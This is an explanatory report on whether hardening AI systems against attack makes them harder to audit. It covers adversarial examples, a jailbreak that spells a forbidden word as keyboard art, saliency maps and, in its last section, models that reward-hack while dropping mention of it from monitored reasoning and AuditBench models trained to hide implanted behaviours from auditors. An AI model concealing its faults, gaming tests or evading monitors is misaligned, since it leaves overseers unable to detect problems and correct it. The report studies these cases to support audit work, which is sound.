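# Robustness Engineering and Auditability: Do Stronger Defences Make AI Systems Harder to Inspect?

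## What does it mean to harden an AI system, and what does it mean to audit one?

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working as intended despite errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. Developers harden a system by adding defences that make it more robust. In an audit, people outside the company check whether the developer's claims about a system are true and whether the system meets the standards that apply to it. Lawmakers increasingly ask for both hardening and audits, and these demands may conflict. Some engineers think that a system becomes harder to inspect as it becomes harder to break, but there is also evidence that certain defences make systems easier to inspect.

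When a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the new images may differ enough from the old ones that a diagnostic model starts to make mistakes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) classes such failures, which involve no attacker, under non-adversarial robustness, and uses adversarial robustness for resistance to deliberate tampering. The difference between a model and a system also matters to auditors. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the filters, instructions and software around it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems as a whole to be robust, but the paper points out that machine-learning researchers mostly study models.

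### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that no viewer would notice. The picture comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who published the method for making it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes the picture.

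The method needs only one step. A classifier's loss is a number that measures how far its answer is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse. The attacker moves all the pixels at once by the same tiny amount ε, each in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

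Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No single pixel changes much, but the effects add up across the image. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in this way misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the errors could not be spotted by looking for low confidence. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method is designed to find a harmful change quickly; a slower search can find a smaller one.

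Text has no pixels to alter, so an attacker may change the form of a request to a chatbot but keep its meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered the same request when the attackers drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or an email that a chatbot reads while doing a task for someone else.

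### Four kinds of defence

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it, so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a precise objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, the attacker adds a change δ to the input x, chosen from a permitted set S, such as all changes that shift no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on one example. The symbol 𝔼 averages this worst case over examples (x, y) from the data distribution D. The outer minimum means choosing the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible.

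The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the pixel-shifting step in smaller moves and pulls the image back into S whenever it leaves. The training procedure then updates θ on the altered images. To see how close the search came to the true worst case, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence of protection against attackers who rely on gradients, though it does not rule out isolated worse points that such a search would miss. Their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% under the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. The objective covers only the changes in S. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues observe in *Robustness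 of Machine Learning Systems*, a survey from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that a developer cannot know every attack a model will meet outside the laboratory.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student typically learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every label (such as 80% panda and 15% bear), not only from the most likely label. Developers often use distillation to obtain a smaller and cheaper model, but in 2016 Papernot and colleagues proposed a version of it as a defence, called defensive distillation. They hoped that training on these probabilities would make the student less sensitive to small changes in its input. The defence did well in their own tests, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it with stronger attacks. Brink and colleagues attribute the overly optimistic early assessment to the narrow range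 of the original tests.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision, often by vote, so an attacker has to find an input that fools enough of them at once. Ensembles can also limit the damage from tampered training data. If the developer trains each model on a separate portion of the data, a tampered portion corrupts only one vote. But models for the same task tend to share mistakes, and an attack built on one often works on another. Vassilev and colleagues report on a commercial detector of phishing pages that combines several models and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using gradients.

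Layered safeguards are several defences around one model, arranged so that one may catch what another misses. A chatbot's developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter out instructions hidden in other people's documents, and add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that checks requests to the main model or its answers and can block them. Since none of these measures stops every attack, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers plan for some attacks to succeed, for example by dividing the work among several language models with different permissions. The original model is then one of many components in the system.

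### What an auditor does

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit in this sense does both and draws on non-public information.

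An auditor reads documents such as safety policies, test reports and records of decisions. The auditor may also read a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The auditor also tests the system's behaviour, both on ordinary inputs and under attack, and inspects the model's internals to learn what produces that behaviour. The auditor then traces how the developer built the system, from the training data to the deployed product, because a fault in the system's answers may come from the data.

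These tasks need different kinds of access, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries to the system and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the parameters that training produced) and its activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes an input), compute gradients, and train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between, for instance when the auditor can see how probable the model made each word of an answer. Casper and colleagues classify access to documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results separately, as outside-the-box access, because even a complete copy of the weights does not contain them. *From Transparency to Accountability and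 Back* (2024) defines white-box access more broadly, to include the source code and the training procedure.

Auditability is how far an outsider can check claims about a system with the evidence, access and time available. Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance, and they can offer only limited assurance when their access falls below a certain minimum. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) extends this professional rule to AI developers. So a defence can reduce auditability without making an audit impossible, leaving the auditor to report on fewer claims or with less confidence.

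### Four obstacles to an audit

People who call AI systems opaque may have any of four obstacles in mind, and the remedy for one can be useless against another.

The model may be hard to explain. In a set of conference slides titled *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) printed arrays of model weights, such as 0.6095 and −0.8295, to show that weights alone reveal nothing about what a model can do. An auditor in this position has the whole model but still cannot say why it behaves as it does. More disclosure of this kind would not help, but better methods of interpreting networks might.

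Test results can mislead even when the model is simple. One cause is gradient masking, in which a defence flattens or scrambles the gradient that standard tests rely on. The pixel-shifting attack then has no direction to follow and fails, so the model looks robust even though harmful inputs still lie close by. The remedy is an adaptive test, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, used adaptive tests to get past 13 existing defences.

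A system with too many parts poses a different problem. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request during an audit, the main model may have refused, a filter may have stopped the request before it reached the model, or another filter may have replaced the model's answer. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with black-box access cannot study such filters separately from the rest of the system. An ablation test helps by removing one component to see what it contributes, but the developer has to let the auditor switch components off.

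Developers also withhold some information. They already keep back details of how someone might use their models towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, those details could themselves assist misuse. Interpretability tools cannot recover documents from a company's files, so the remedy is legal and organisational. A few members of the audit team might read the material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

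### The claim and the opposing claim

The strongest case that robustness reduces auditability comes from how individual defences affect the auditor's evidence. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly larger capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, and that the boundary it draws between classes can be far more complicated, which leaves more to explain. Brink and colleagues warn that defences that break up or transform the input before the model classifies it may make it impossible to work out how the model arrived at an output. Some developers return only a label, without probabilities, to make the model harder for thieves to copy, but this also withholds the probabilities from an auditor who can only send queries. Ensembles and safeguards add more parts to a system, and Brundage and colleagues expect that as systems come to contain several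 interacting models, the final output will reveal less about how it was produced. Developers also have a security reason to keep the workings of a safeguard secret. On this view the conflict is structural, because auditors and attackers use many of the same tools, so a defence that hides information from attackers also hides it from auditors.

NIST staff have given the claim some authority. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues assert a trade-off between explainability and adversarial robustness, and Vassilev goes further in a set of slides, saying that it is impossible to maximise both at once. The support is thin, because one of the two works that the taxonomy cites for the trade-off is, judging by its title, about interpretability and fairness, and the slides offer no proof. Even if both cannot be maximised at once, a system that falls well short of the best achievable combination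 can still improve on one without losing on the other, as Vassilev and colleagues themselves note of accuracy and robustness.

The opposing claim is that some defences make a model easier to inspect. Adversarial examples may work because image classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a human viewer. Adversarial training penalises reliance on patterns that small changes can disturb, so the remaining features should be closer to the ones a person would point to. Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy also contains the trade-off, write that adversarial training yields models with "more semantic meaning" than standard ones. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, accepts this for images but warns that explanations can get worse for other kinds of data. A similar argument can be made for some layered safeguards. A classifier safeguard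 is a separate component with a narrow job, so an auditor could test it alone if the developer allowed it. It is much harder to isolate a tendency to refuse requests when training has spread it through the main model.

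## Does adversarial training make a model harder to explain?

Most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to explain. The pictures that researchers use to explain a model's decisions tend to be clearer after adversarial training. It is less certain that the clearer pictures are also more accurate, and there is little evidence about language models.

These pictures, called saliency maps, mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. The simplest kind, a plain-gradient map, colours each pixel according to how much a small change to it would change the score of the predicted class. A common variant, integrated gradients, averages these values over a series of images that fade in from a blank picture to the real one. Attackers also use gradients to build adversarial examples, so a defence that changes the gradients is likely to change the maps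 as well.

### Clearer maps from robust image models

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features a person would notice. The researchers only rescaled and clipped the values, so the clarity did not come from a clean-up method.

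Another experiment used attacks that changed the images much more than those in training. The altered images for a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for a robust network often looked like pictures of another class. This suggests that the robust network's gradients carry real information and that gradient masking does not explain its robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory", and the evidence consisted of pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, observed that claims about robust models and human vision still rested mostly on visualisations. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) destroyed either the textures or the shapes in test images and measured how accurately standard and robust networks classified them. The robust networks relied more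 on overall shape and less on texture than the standard ones.

An artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues helps to explain why a robust model might be easier to describe. The label y is either +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many weaker features is mostly noise, with an average of ηy, where η is a small number. A standard classifier can average the weak features to cancel out the noise and be right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can change each weak feature's average from ηy to −ηy, and the classifier then gets almost everything wrong. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Explaining this classifier requires describing only one feature, but it is less accurate than the standard one on ordinary inputs.

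### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, asked why the maps of robust models look like the images they explain. They began with a linear classifier that has two classes and a boundary through the origin. It multiplies each pixel of x by a weight, adds up the results to get the score w·x, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The gradient of the score is w, so w is the saliency map for every input. The shortest way to change the class is to move x straight towards the boundary, along the direction of w. The distance is

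$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\varphi|$$

where φ is the angle between x and w. This distance measures robustness, because it is the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary. It also measures how well the map aligns with the image, because for a given x it is largest when w and x lie along the same line.

An image with two pixels, x = (3, 4), has length 5. If w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the distance is w·x = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The map has the same proportions as the image, and no w gives a larger distance. If w = (1, 0), the distance is 3, and the map marks only the first pixel. So the classifier whose map looks more like the image is also harder to fool at this input.

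Yet both maps are perfectly faithful to their classifiers, since each contains all the weights. The map (1, 0) looks less like the image, but it correctly shows that the second pixel has no effect. So even in this simplest case, a map's resemblance to the image doesn't indicate how faithful it is to the model.

The link between distance and alignment weakens when the score includes a constant b. The distance becomes |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, while the alignment stays the same. With w = (1, 0) and b = 7, the distance from (3, 4) to the boundary is 10, but the alignment is still 3.

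Many image networks behave like a linear classifier with a constant in a small region around each input, and both the weights and the constant change from region to region. Having several classes loosens the link further. A saliency map shows what raises the score of the predicted class, whereas the distance to the boundary depends on that class's lead over its closest rival. Etmann and colleagues combined these effects in a bound:

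$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\alpha(x)+\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert \bar g^{\dagger}-\bar g\rVert+\frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}$$

The left side is the distance to the boundary, estimated as if the network were linear near x. The first term on the right, α(x), is the alignment between map and image. In the second term, g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, and g† is the gradient of that score's lead over the score of the closest rival class; the bars mean both are rescaled to length 1. In the third term, β† is the constant part of that lead. When the second and third terms are large, a network can be robust even if its map does not match the image.

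To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a series of networks on ImageNet, using a penalty on large gradients instead of adversarial training to make them robust. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on digits it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images within one network, robustness and alignment were closely correlated for digits but not visibly correlated for ImageNet. They attribute the lack of correlation to the strong non-linearity of networks for such a complex task. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the median result that the map for one disputed photograph is good.

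Adversarial training also tends to make saliency maps sparse, with a few strong pixels and many near zero. The linear case again gives the intuition. If an attacker may shift each pixel by at most ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For w = (0.6, 0.8) this is 1.4ε, and for w = (1, 0) it is ε. Training against this attacker penalises the sum, which tends to push small weights to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the attacker's budget shrinks. In the limit, among the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, training selects one that minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity. Their objective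 matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions, and the proof does not cover deep networks, but the result suggests that the maps are sparse because the model responds to fewer pixels.

### Training a model to have clear maps

If robustness produces clear maps, training for clear maps might produce robustness. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with two additions to the usual training loss:

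$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \lambda_d\cos\big(J(x),\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\lVert J(x)\rVert$$

Here J(x) is the network's plain-gradient map for the correct class, and I(x) is a target map that the researchers supply. The middle term rewards the network for matching the direction of the target, and the last term penalises large gradients. The constants λ set the strength of these two terms. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network, whose maps the researchers smoothed by averaging over 50 noisy copies of each image.

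One test used handwritten digits and let an attacker shift each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network classified 9.3% of the attacked images correctly, and a network trained to match the target maps classified 66.9%. A network trained to match maps whose pixels had been randomly scrambled still reached 54.4%. On small colour photographs with a weaker attack, the corresponding figures were 0.7%, 46.6% and 29.2%. A scrambled map contains no useful information about the image, so most of the gain must come from the penalty on large gradients.

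The rest of the benefit comes from the content of the maps, though some of this may be robustness copied from the network that supplied them. Smoothed maps from a standard network worked about as well as scrambled ones (56.0% on digits and 28.0% on photographs). Noack and colleagues argue that the method does more than copy robustness, because under the strongest attack on digits their network reached 11.5%, while the network that supplied the maps reached 5.5%. They do not propose the method as a practical defence, since it requires a robust model to begin with.

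Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used a different training objective on several datasets and network designs, and also found that models with human-aligned gradients were significantly more robust. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the gradients of increasingly robust models with an independent estimate of how to make an image more typical of the data, and found that the similarity rose up to an intermediate level of robustness and then fell. The most robust models also lost accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet.

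### Is a clearer map more faithful?

A faithful saliency map identifies all the regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. People cannot judge whether a map is faithful by looking at it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, cites Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some saliency methods respond little to changes in the model's parameters. Such a method can produce a convincing outline of a tumour whether or not the model uses the tumour.

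Researchers instead test a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction worsens. These tests also have problems, because the result depends on how many pixels are removed at once, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. Replacing the pixels with one fixed colour can distort the result, so newer tests use replacements that look more like ordinary image content.

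Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, ran removal tests on PreResNet10 and VGG19, two networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They compared standard training with adversarial training, a penalty on large gradients, and their own penalty on neurons that react strongly to random noise. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared standard and adversarial training on pictures of clothing, small colour photographs and the same ten-class photographs. Higher scores in the table mean more faithful maps, but the two teams used different scales.

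| Study and test | Type of map | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshe and colleagues, PreResNet10 | Integrated gradients | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| Moshe and colleagues, VGG19 | Integrated gradients | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, clothing | Plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, small photographs | Plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, ten-class photographs | Plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 |
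| Bhusal and colleagues, clothing | Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, small photographs | Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, ten-class photographs | Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust models have more faithful explanations. Their PreResNet10 results support this, but their VGG19 results do not. Adversarial training made the VGG19 explanation maps sparser and much less sensitive to small changes in the image, but slightly less faithful on both of the team's measures. The adversarially trained VGG19 network was the most robust, with 42% accuracy under attack compared with 13% for the network trained with the team's own penalty, but the penalty gave better faithfulness scores.

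Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain-gradient maps, without telling them which model had produced each one. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement that they trusted the model's classification rose from 2.02 for standard models to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. The students saw images of clothing and small photographs, and adversarial training had barely changed how faithful the maps were on either dataset. The clearer maps raised trust in models that were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from both datasets.

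In the same experiments, adversarial training made the maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the image. But relative to the change in the model's output, the maps changed more than before. On images of clothing, a measure of this instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Two inputs that the model treats almost identically can therefore receive noticeably different explanations. Adding a smoothing step inside the network reduced the figure to 11.77, but on small photographs it made almost no difference.

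### Beyond images

Cresswell warns with good reason that explanations can become less faithful for data other than images. The argument for images assumes that people ignore the small changes the model learns to ignore. But a person reading a contract would not ignore a missing "not", and a lender cannot tell by looking which small changes to a loan application are meaningless. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of permitted changes depends on the domain.

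The studies that Cresswell cites support the warning only indirectly. Judging by their titles, two of them, by Carlini and Wagner on speech recognition and by Jia and Liang on reading comprehension, are about attacks. They bear on whether such systems can be fooled, not on whether adversarial training makes their explanations worse. For the loss of faithfulness, Cresswell cites a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, whose title concerns convolutional networks, the design most common in image classification. By contrast, Noack and colleagues list a study by Chalasani and colleagues on structured datasets among those that found more interpretable gradients after adversarial training. Cresswell's warning is a reason to test each kind of data separately, but it does not establish that explanations generally get worse outside images.

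### Features inside the network

An auditor with white-box access can also study a network's internal features, the patterns that its activations represent. This is difficult partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Two features in a plane can lie at right angles, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. If three features share the plane at angles of 120 degrees, a change of 1 along one of them shifts the reading of each of the others by −0.5. Overlap makes it harder to tell what any one neuron represents. It may also help attackers, who could change many features slightly so that the side effects add up.

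If overlap does make networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that it does in toy models, which are very small networks built for study. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. However, their robust models were often more robust than their overlap predicted, so the amount of overlap is not the whole explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that overlap fell because the robust toy models used less of the available information. They had dropped features that help to predict the label but that an attacker can easily disturb, like the weak ones in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

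Results are less consistent outside toy models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measured overlap with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Adversarial training did not always reduce the overlap, and its effect depended on the task's complexity relative to the network's size. Less overlap would not guarantee a simple explanation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used adversarial training to show that the simplicity of a network's features does not always predict the size of its circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task.

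The closest work on language models starts with the features rather than with adversarial training. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) fine-tuned models so that their features lay almost at right angles, without losing performance on the task. It leaves open whether this separation would also make the models harder to attack. It is still only a hypothesis that adversarial training would give a chatbot clearer internal features.

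### What a regulator could use

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a diagnostic model relies on the lung or on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A sparse, faithful map could settle this quickly for a given image. With a robust model, an inspector could also apply the large changes that Tsipras and colleagues used to see what would have to differ for the model to reach another diagnosis, whereas a standard model would mostly produce noise.

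Other regulatory questions are harder to answer with a map. Cresswell points out that explanations can conceal discrimination by failing to reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute. Attackers can also alter an input so that the explanation changes greatly while the prediction stays the same. A patient who contests a decision needs an explanation of that decision, but the evidence that robust models have better maps consists largely of averages over many images.

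PreResNet10 and VGG19 gave opposite results under the same kind of training, so a developer who offers saliency maps as evidence should supply removal tests for the model under review. The regulator would also need to know how the tester chose and replaced the pixels, and how much accuracy the model lost through adversarial training. A regulator who can only query the model would have to rely on the developer's gradient maps.

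## Can training against known failures hide them from an auditor?

Adversarial training of an image classifier penalises wrong labels, and anyone with the correct labels can check whether the errors have gone. Developers of language models often have no correct answers to check against. They penalise what they can observe, such as an admission or a suspicious phrase, so training may remove the sign of a fault without fixing the fault. Researchers have produced this result in models they built for the purpose, and Google found it in one of its own small training runs. There is much less evidence that ordinary training against misuse has the same effect.

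### Removing a fault and removing its signs

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Let f be the share of tasks on which it cheats, and s the share of those cases in which its written reasoning mentions the cheating. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning finds cheating on a share d of all tasks:

$$d = f \times s$$

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and mentions it in 90% of those cases, so a reviewer who relies on these mentions finds cheating on 18% of tasks. The developer then penalises every case the reviewer finds, and the detected rate falls to 6%. The model may now cheat on only 6.7% of tasks and mention it as often as before, or it may still cheat on 20% of tasks but mention it in only 30% of those cases. Both outcomes reduce the penalty by the same amount, so the penalty alone does not favour less cheating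 over fewer mentions. To tell which has happened, an auditor has to measure cheating without relying on the model's mentions, for example by examining the programs. Gradient masking creates a similar problem for image models, because it disables the standard test without removing the weakness.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers run monitors that search this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents Google's safety work on a new model, describes a case in which training weakened that evidence. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning.

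*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

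The share of shortcuts that were mentioned, s, fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is much larger because it is a fall in the number of words, not shortcuts. A developer who tracked those words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

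In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though this compares only two small runs. Even at the end of the penalised run, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts were still mentioned in the reasoning, so the monitor had lost only part of its value.

Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against its monitors. This policy protects the evidence from one kind of damage, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning being monitored is complete. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

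### AuditBench

Google knew what kind of fault to look for and could compare the reasoning with the solutions, but auditors often don't know in advance what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this harder task. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

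The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model with the behaviour. Many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to confess. The weaker form of this adversarial training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two strengths of adversarial training gave 56 models.

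Sheshadri and colleagues report in a March 2026 summary that, before the adversarial training, transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%. Yet all 56 models still displayed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. As the team intended, the training had removed the most convenient sign of the fault but left the fault in place.

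The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate model judged whether any guess was right. The team ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations. One configuration offered only plain chat, and the others added a single tool to it:

- Four tools worked from outside the model. Some changed the form of the prompt, for instance by starting the model's answer for it or by having it continue raw text outside the chat format.
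- Three tools automated these methods, using a helper model to write many varied prompts.
- Five white-box tools read or altered the model's activations. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which describe activations in words.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat alone. It reliably found behaviours such as flattery that appear in ordinary answers. It did best with the three automated tools, succeeding in 58.0% of runs with the tool for continuing raw text, 53.2% with the one for generating the user's side of a conversation and 51.6% with the one for starting the model's answer. Without the helper model, these methods did no better than plain chat.

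The automated tools were particularly useful for behaviours that depend on context. When the investigator made one transcript-trained model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs. White-box tools helped with other behaviours but not this one. Using plain chat, the investigator found a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder was also available.

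Averaged over the tools, the investigator's success rate was highest (51.3%) on document-trained models with the weaker adversarial training and lowest (22.2%) on transcript-trained models with the stronger training. On those transcript-trained models, the investigator succeeded less often with nine of the twelve added tools than with plain chat, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

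### How much of the difference comes from adversarial training?

The 29-point gap overstates the effect of training against confession, because the easiest and hardest groups also differ in how the team implanted the behaviour. The following results from Sheshadri and colleagues allow a fairer comparison of the two strengths of adversarial training.

| Measure | Models | Weaker training | Stronger training |
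|---|---|---|---|
| Success with plain chat | Both kinds, averaged | about 37% | about 34% |
| Success with the best tool | Document-trained | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| White-box tools compared with plain chat | Document-trained | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| White-box tools compared with plain chat | Transcript-trained | about level | −3.8 points |

The figures in the first row are calculated from published averages. With the weaker training, plain chat succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% of those on transcript-trained models. All four groups are the same size and the overall average is 35.5%, so the average success rate with the stronger training must be about 34%.

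The stronger training nearly eliminated confessions but lowered plain chat's score by only about three points on average, and the best tool's score on document-trained models by four. An investigator who can observe the behaviour doesn't need a confession. The loss was greater on transcript-trained models, where the automated tools' modest gains after the weaker training largely disappeared after the stronger training.

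A tool can leave an investigator worse off than no tool at all by producing false leads, which Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes followed. One white-box technique, steering, shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, but steering often produced admissions of faults the models did not have. The negative figures therefore reflect how well this investigator used these tools, as well as how much evidence the activations contained.

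On document-trained models, *AuditBench*'s honesty-steering tool found the hidden behaviour in 35–39% of runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an improved version of the tool and found the behaviour in 83–91% of runs, with high rates after both the weaker and the stronger training. Plain chat found it in 42–44%. The stronger training therefore did not stop white-box tools from finding the behaviour in these models.

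Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An investigator with this add-on succeeded on 59% of *AuditBench* runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description.

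*WaXup* (2026) improved the training of such add-ons. The reported gains imply that, with the improved add-ons, transcript-trained models described their behaviour correctly in about 23% of answers after the weaker adversarial training and about 24% after the stronger. The strength of that training made almost no difference to this tool's results, although it had made a large difference to the results of direct questioning. How much adversarial training hides therefore depends heavily on the auditor's tools, and an auditor using last year's tools may miss behaviour that newer tools would reveal.

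### Concealment or lost self-knowledge?

A model that stops confessing may still represent the fault internally and withhold it, or the training may have damaged its ability to describe its own behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) examined this question on the document-trained *AuditBench* models. When pressed directly, models with the weaker adversarial training confessed in 22% of answers and those with the stronger training in 0.3%. The paper also used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. This text named the hidden behaviour 32–41% of the time after the weaker training and 5–6% after the stronger.

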